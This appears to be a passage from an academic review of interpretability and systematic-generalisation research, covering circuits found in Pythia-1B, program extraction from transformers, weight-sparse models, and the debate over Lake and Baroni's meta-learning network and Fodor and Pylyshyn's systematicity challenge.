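In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined how a larger model, the billion-parameter Pythia-1B, closes nested brackets. The standard symbolic algorithm uses a stack. It adds each opening bracket to a list and removes the latest one when that bracket closes, so the last item always determines the correct closing bracket.

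The researchers found directions in the model's vectors that encode the current token, the contents of the stack, the position and the answer. When they removed everything else from the outputs of 24 components, the model kept 76.3 per cent of its preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. Keeping 64 more directions per component, which nobody has interpreted, raised this to 91.9 per cent, so the model also uses information that the stack algorithm leaves out. The stack directions still matter, since removing them from the early components reduced accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random directions had little effect.

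These percentages depend on what replaces the removed activations. When Ji and colleagues set the outputs of the eight first-layer heads to zero, the model's preference for the right bracket fell by half. When they used each head's average output at that position instead, it fell by only 4 per cent.

### Proofs that assume the worst

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume that whatever they have not explained does as much harm as possible, so they don't have to choose a replacement for it. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the numbers are 12, 11, 10 and 5, the 12 receives about 73 per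 cent of the attention.

The researchers then used this explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs can also prove such a bound, without any understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it shows which cases need no separate check. The table gives the average results for three kinds of proof.

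| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are actually 99.9 per cent accurate, so the shorter proofs account for only part of their accuracy. Cruder approximations about as long as the last proof guaranteed almost no accuracy. Among proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues found stronger guarantees for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

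A guarantee can be weak even when the network follows the algorithm closely. Much of the difficulty in proving a stronger one comes from small errors with no apparent pattern. Twenty errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 4 or 5, but a proof that cannot rule out the worst case has to allow for 20. Gross and colleagues suspect that why such errors don't build up often has no short explanation. If so, a network could follow an algorithm almost perfectly without any short proof that it does.

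### Extracting code from trained networks

Researchers were already describing small recurrent networks as finite-state automata in the 1990s, as Barez and colleagues recount. In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues automated the extraction of Python programs from such networks. Their method, MIPS, approximates the network's internal state with whole numbers and searches for a formula that updates them. For a network that tracks whether it has read an odd number of 1s, the formula could be

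s′ = s + x − 2sx

where s is the old state, x is the next digit, and s′ is the new state. If s and x are both 1, s′ is 0.

MIPS found working programs for 32 of 62 tasks. Transformers are harder to convert because their vectors mix many quantities. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a transformer that keeps its quantities separate. By the end of training, each head copies from a single position, and each feedforward unit combines two numbers. The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks that simple formulas can express, compared with 21 for MIPS. The design also affects which algorithm the network learns. Without the feedforward units, the network learned to attend to the larger of two numbers instead of calculating it.

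Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small, ordinary transformers with up to four layers. They first proved that any transformer like GPT-2 can be rewritten exactly as a program in a version of RASP, provided its rescaling steps can be made linear. We learn little about the network's algorithm from this alone, because the program can be enormous. The program for one network, which finds the most frequent symbol in a string, had 16,201,616 lines. They then deleted lines and replaced learned tables with standard operations, as long as the program still matched the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. The program for this network shrank to three lines, which average the symbols seen so far and choose the most common.

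The method succeeded only when the network also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on. In those cases, it succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks and for 9 of the 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. It failed for the three algorithmic tasks and three formal languages where the network did not handle longer inputs.

The extracted programs are readable, but they are not always symbolic in the classical sense. One of them decides which bracket can come next by comparing the proportions of opening and closing brackets so far, whereas a programmer would normally keep a count. The language allows arbitrary tables of real numbers and attention spread over many positions, so a short program can still describe continuous processing.

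Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a short program, though it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, have replaced parts of models with up to 3 billion parameters. They asked a language model to write Python functions that predict where each attention head attends. They scored each function by its overlap with the real attention:

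overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

where A is the head's attention to each position and Â is the program's prediction. If a head divides its attention 0.7 to 0.3 and the program predicts 1 to 0, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54 per cent.

Replacing a quarter of the heads' attention patterns with programs, starting with the patterns the programs fitted best, increased perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Programs written for a different kind of head increased it by more than 1,000 per cent once they had replaced the patterns of 5 to 10 per cent of the heads. But many of the best-fitted heads attend mostly to the first token and do little. On question-answering tests, deleting heads worked about as well as using programs until about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third of those in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) were gone.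 The programs also determine only where a head attends. The network still computes what the head copies from that position and how the result affects later layers.

### Networks trained to have simple circuits

Another option is to simplify networks during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained OpenAI models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

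One circuit determines whether a string should close with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records its type, and an attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and performs the task almost perfectly when the researchers fix every other node at its average value. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in weight-sparse models have an understandable role, unlike those in ordinary models.

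A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, though it appears to count them. In 20 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.1, but two in 80 tokens give only 0.025. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

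Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with mappings between their internal states. When they changed the type of quotation mark recorded in the sparse model and transferred that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. This is early evidence that sparse circuits can reveal how ordinary networks work, but it does not show that every circuit in one model has a counterpart in the other. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

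### What the unexplained part could be

When a program reproduces only part of a network's behaviour, the extraction method may be at fault. Huang and colleagues extracted programs from networks that check brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 levels deep, but failed at 3 levels because they could not make the rescaling steps linear. It would be odd if training had produced a short program at the other depths but not at 3. Networks that perform modular multiplication also seemed to need a messy procedure until researchers analysed them in more suitable coordinates. If the method is the problem, a better one should find a shorter or more accurate program in the same weights. Researchers can also test a method on networks compiled with Tracr, whose programs they already know.

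The unexplained part might instead be harmless redundancy. In that case, removing all of it should leave the network's behaviour unchanged, and some of it may take over the same steps when the main circuit is damaged. Testing this requires removing components together as well as one at a time. At one point in Pythia-1B's training, removing the eight first-layer heads together lowered its preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of removing them individually added up to 0.08. In Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition, removing everything outside the algorithm improved performance, so the remainder was dispensable. The uninterpreted directions in Pythia-1B do affect its behaviour, since restoring them brought back about 16 percentage points of the model's preference.

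A remainder that affects behaviour and persists across methods could be processing with no short symbolic description. A program should then improve only slowly as researchers add lines to it. Some of Huang and colleagues' networks fit this pattern, resisting simplification even when the program had to match them only on inputs of the lengths used in training. But a long list of special cases is still a program, so the lack of a short one does not by itself establish the subsymbolic view.

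Better evidence would come from testing which of two descriptions of similar length, one symbolic and one continuous, predicts more of the network's errors and responses to interventions. The bracket circuit is a small example. A rule that counts brackets gives the right answer for short lists but needs exceptions for long ones, while a rule that averages them predicts both the successes and the failures. If neither kind of description did well on a harder task, that would support a possibility that Gao and colleagues take seriously, that more capable models perform some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

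## Systematic generalisation and its failures

Someone who knows how to carry may still answer 75 to 47 + 38. We call this a slip because the person knows the rule but something interfered with its use. A network's mistakes may also be slips, as a defender of the implementational view can argue, or they may be the normal result of a procedure that never contained the rule. To find out which, researchers test networks on new combinations of familiar parts, because a symbolic rule should work equally well for every combination.

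### Training on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave people and a transformer the same test in an invented language. Four of its words stand for colours and three for operations on colours.

| Instruction | Output | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| dax | red | none |
| dax fep | red red red | repeat a colour three times |
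| wif blicket dax | green red green | surround one colour with another |
| dax kiki lug | blue red | put the second part before the first |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green | surround, then reorder |

The fourth colour word appeared in the examples only on its own, so any instruction that used it with an operation was new. The 25 participants studied 14 examples and then answered 10 new instructions. Their answers followed the rules 80.7 per cent of the time, and 72.5 per cent of the time when the correct answer was longer than any output they had studied.

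Lake and Baroni first trained the transformer, which had 1.4 million parameters, on 100,000 other languages of this kind. For each language, it received the examples and a new instruction in one string and had to produce the output. The meanings of the words changed from one language to the next, so memorising that "dax" means red would not have helped. Lake and Baroni then fixed the weights and gave the network the same test that people had taken. The most systematic of their networks made no mistakes when it gave its most probable answers.

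Lake and Baroni also tried this kind of training on SCAN, a standard test in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Errors on new uses of "jump" fell from 99 to 0.2 per cent. But the network failed every time the correct sequence was longer than any it had trained on. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

### Colours that should not matter

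A rule over variables should work whichever colours fill them. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this on a version of the network that had been trained only on correct answers. They generated 100 random instructions in the language that people had learned, and ran each one under every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 instructions correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some of them, and 25 under none.

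One instruction, with its operations translated into English, was "green surround yellow after yellow thrice". The examples had shown yellow only on its own. The right answer is three yellows followed by green, yellow, green. Over 4,320 assignments of words and colours, the network gave the right answer 46 per cent of the time. Another 24 per cent of its answers fitted a different grouping of the words, and 30 per cent fitted no grouping.

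Lake and Baroni's test had included a very similar instruction, "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice", which the network answered correctly. But the answer is six yellows however one groups the words, so the network could get it right without putting anything in the correct order.

Accuracy on the green and yellow instruction also depended on which colour the examples had held back. It was 62 per cent when that colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow, though the rules treat all colours alike. Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the order of the examples might explain the difference. Shuffling the examples raised accuracy to 73 per cent for green and 41 per cent for yellow, but a large gap remained.

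Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the operation that repeats a colour three times. The network could learn to repeat a colour between two and eight times, but not once or nine times. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight colours. Outside that range, the network could not even copy an answer that was already in its input. A new network trained without any operations of length four could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although its training included operations of lengths three and five.

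Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found similar faults in another version of the network. In one language, the network grouped the words of an instruction differently depending on the colour. They also checked the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. Apart from the choice of words and colours, 179 of them used a set of operations that had already occurred together in training. Good results on these languages may therefore depend partly on memory.

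### Practice as an explanation

Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply. They had conceded in their original article that meta-learning alone would not let a standard network handle languages unlike those in its training. Irie and Lake (2024) develop the idea behind the experiment in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, arguing that networks used to fail tests of systematicity because their training neither rewarded the skill nor let them practise it. They accept that a network trained this way on one kind of problem will probably fail on very different kinds.

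This account predicts the failure at nine repetitions, which the network was never trained on. It does not predict the network's difficulty with yellow, because Lake and Baroni assigned colours to words at random throughout training.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Lake and Baroni do not show how their training guarantees systematic behaviour or explain why it appears. This objection would stand even if the network made no mistakes, because Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why minds are systematic, and a network's good performance does not answer that question.

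A defender of Lake and Baroni can answer that practice explains systematicity. But then a gap in practice leaves a gap in ability, as with the network that could not repeat a colour four times, and Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that no minds have such gaps. If human systematicity comes from practice, either people have these gaps too, or their experience is varied enough to prevent them.

Some evidence suggests that experience matters for systematic generalisation. Lake and Baroni point out that children are not born able to combine functions as adults do, and that this ability seems to change between infancy and pre-school age. But Irie and Lake knew of no successful network that had learned from the kinds and amounts of experience a child has.

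### What high scores rule out

Goodale and Mascarenhas extend their conclusion to current neural networks in general, which they say do not behave systematically, though their experiments used a very small network. They also cite Lake and Baroni's supplementary material, which reports that GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023, scored 58 per cent on the invented languages.

Models have improved greatly since then. Irie and Lake proposed testing their approach on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. Many puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, require several rules at once. In May 2025, François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 had scored 3 per cent. Later models have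 scored far higher, so it is no longer plausible that neural networks cannot combine rules in new ways.

A system's capacity does not reveal its mechanism. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A language with ten names and ten predicates has 100 simple sentences. A speaker who knows the 20 words and how to combine them would use the language in the same way as one who has memorised 100 separate sentence meanings. To distinguish them, Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and testing whether the speaker understands it with the other nine predicates. The speaker who had only memorised sentences would fail.

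ARC-AGI-2 resembles Evans's test because its puzzles are new to the solver, so a high score can't come from memorised answers alone. But the solver could still be using another non-symbolic method. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) give an example from animal research in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. In one task, an animal sees two matching items and has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Some animals succeeded by responding to how varied the items were, without reasoning about whether they were the same. Vegner and colleagues conclude that behaviour is good evidence of systematic representations only if nothing else could produce it, and that researchers usually have to look inside the model to find out.

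As Griffiths and colleagues mention, developers now train models to reason step by step in text before they answer. This text is a string of separate symbols that the model can read back. A model might therefore combine rules in the text, much as a person does with pencil and paper, while the network that produces each token works in some other way.

### Slips and missing rules

People gave the wrong answer to about a fifth of Lake and Baroni's instructions, so occasional errors cannot show that a system lacks rules. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker can make a grammatical mistake and still know the grammar. Defenders of symbolic accounts can say that networks likewise have the right rules but sometimes fail to apply them. Vegner and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which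 one part of a network has systematic representations but a later part that processes them before the output is not systematic.

Without a test, this defence would excuse any error. An error should count as a slip only if it has a cause other than the lack of a rule, such as limited memory or distraction, and removing that cause removes the error. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of deeply nested sentences passes this test, because people do better with pencil and paper. The network's failure to repeat a colour once does not, because repeating a colour once requires less memory than repeating it twice, and the network could produce single colours in answer to single words. The effect of yellow also fails unless someone can identify an independent source of interference.

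The 25 instructions that the network always got wrong are harder to interpret, because it may have consistently applied an unintended rule. Woydt and colleagues call such errors systematic. They give the example of a language in which the network treated a word for "twice" as if it meant "three times", perhaps because the only example that contained the word also contained the word for "three times". They consider errors without any pattern much worse. But a symbol system with a faulty part could also make random errors, so such errors do not prove that the rule is missing. Errors that depend on something the rule ignores, such as the choice of colour, are better evidence.

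Human errors on this test also followed patterns. About a quarter of them came from treating every word as a colour, so that three words produced three circles. Lake and Baroni compared several models by the logarithm of the probability each assigned to people's answers, where a number closer to zero means a better fit. A symbolic model that applied the rules but sometimes answered at random scored −538.8. When its errors followed people's biases, it scored −357.2, almost the same as the network's −358.1.

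A symbolic system with biases therefore explains the human results as well as the network does. Lake and Baroni had also trained the network to make errors of these kinds about as often as people did, so its similarity to people is weak evidence that it works as they do. The network fit better in a separate test, in which people guessed the meanings of instructions without any examples, but it had trained on other participants' guesses for this test, while the symbolic model could use only three biases.

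People's biases concern the form of an instruction and would apply to any colour, so their errors look more like slips than the network's do. But Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new instructions. They strongly doubt that people would show the same gaps, and they think anyone who defends the network should run that test.

### Errors that follow content and frequency

Human reasoning sometimes depends on content that a rule ignores. For example, the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers is invalid, but it is easy to accept because its conclusion is true. Language models make the same kind of mistake, as discussed earlier. Griffiths and colleagues add that training data statistics can interfere with systematic reasoning in language models, and that people are also sensitive to prior expectations.

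A classicist can explain the error about roses as competition between logic and memory, since the conclusion does not follow from the premises but is remembered as true. If so, the error should disappear when the argument is about invented things, because there is nothing to remember about them. If people or models still did better with some meaningless words than with others, competition from knowledge could not be the reason. Nor can it explain the effect of yellow, because the network had learned nothing about yellow that would favour a wrong answer.

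Frequency is harder to interpret. In Goodale and Mascarenhas's experiments, accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose from two to eight, but operations with more repetitions were also rarer in training. Longer outputs might be harder, which would count as a limit on performance. The network trained without operations of length four shows that length is not the whole explanation, because it had trained on both shorter and longer operations. Frequency is not the whole explanation either, because a network trained equally often on all lengths from two to eight struggled to generalise at all.

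Sensitivity to the order of examples, which Goodale and Mascarenhas regard as a sign of fragility, is even weaker evidence against rules, because people are sensitive to order too. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a task that people learn more easily when examples of the same kind are grouped than when they are mixed. Networks trained on many related tasks showed the same advantage, and also succeeded on new combinations of colours and animals.

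### Compositional codes without compositional behaviour

Errors on new combinations are puzzling because trained networks often have compositional representations. As the previous sections described, McCoy and colleagues could predict a network's vectors from a formula that binds items to positions, even for pairs they had left out when fitting it. In earlier research, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object, although one might expect a network that represents items and positions this way to handle any item in any position.

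McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop the regular code only for the combinations it meets in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that learns a separate vector for each word. In its vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". With invented numbers, if "king" is [5, 1], "man" is [1, 1] and "woman" is [1, 3], the result is [5, 3], and training will have placed "queen" near that point. But if "queen" never occurs in the training text, its vector stays at some random starting value, such as [−2, 0]. The vectors for familiar words are still compositional, but word2vec has no rule that would produce the missing one.

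This solves the puzzle in principle, because the pairs that McCoy and colleagues left out of their formula were not new to the networks. However, unlike a table, a transformer computes the vector for a sentence with weights that it also uses for other sentences, so what it learns about one combination can affect another. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that their explanation holds for the models they studied.

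Vegner and colleagues' point about later parts of a network suggests another explanation. The network may produce the right vector for "hedgehog" as an object, but its later layers may have learned to read only familiar combinations. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by constructing the vector from the formula and inserting it into the network. If the network then answered correctly, the fault would lie in how it produces the vector rather than in how its later layers read it. A wrong answer would point to the later layers.

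More varied training can reduce these failures. Li and Webb's networks could use familiar tokens in new roles only when the vocabulary was large. Lake and Baroni tested a network on COGS, which requires translating English sentences into logical formulas. Repeatedly exchanging the meanings of words during training reduced its errors on new uses of words from 6.1 to 0.9 per cent, but it still failed every time on three types of new and more complex sentence structure. A classical grammar would use the same rules to put a new word into a familiar structure and to build a larger structure from familiar ones, but this network had learned to do only the first.
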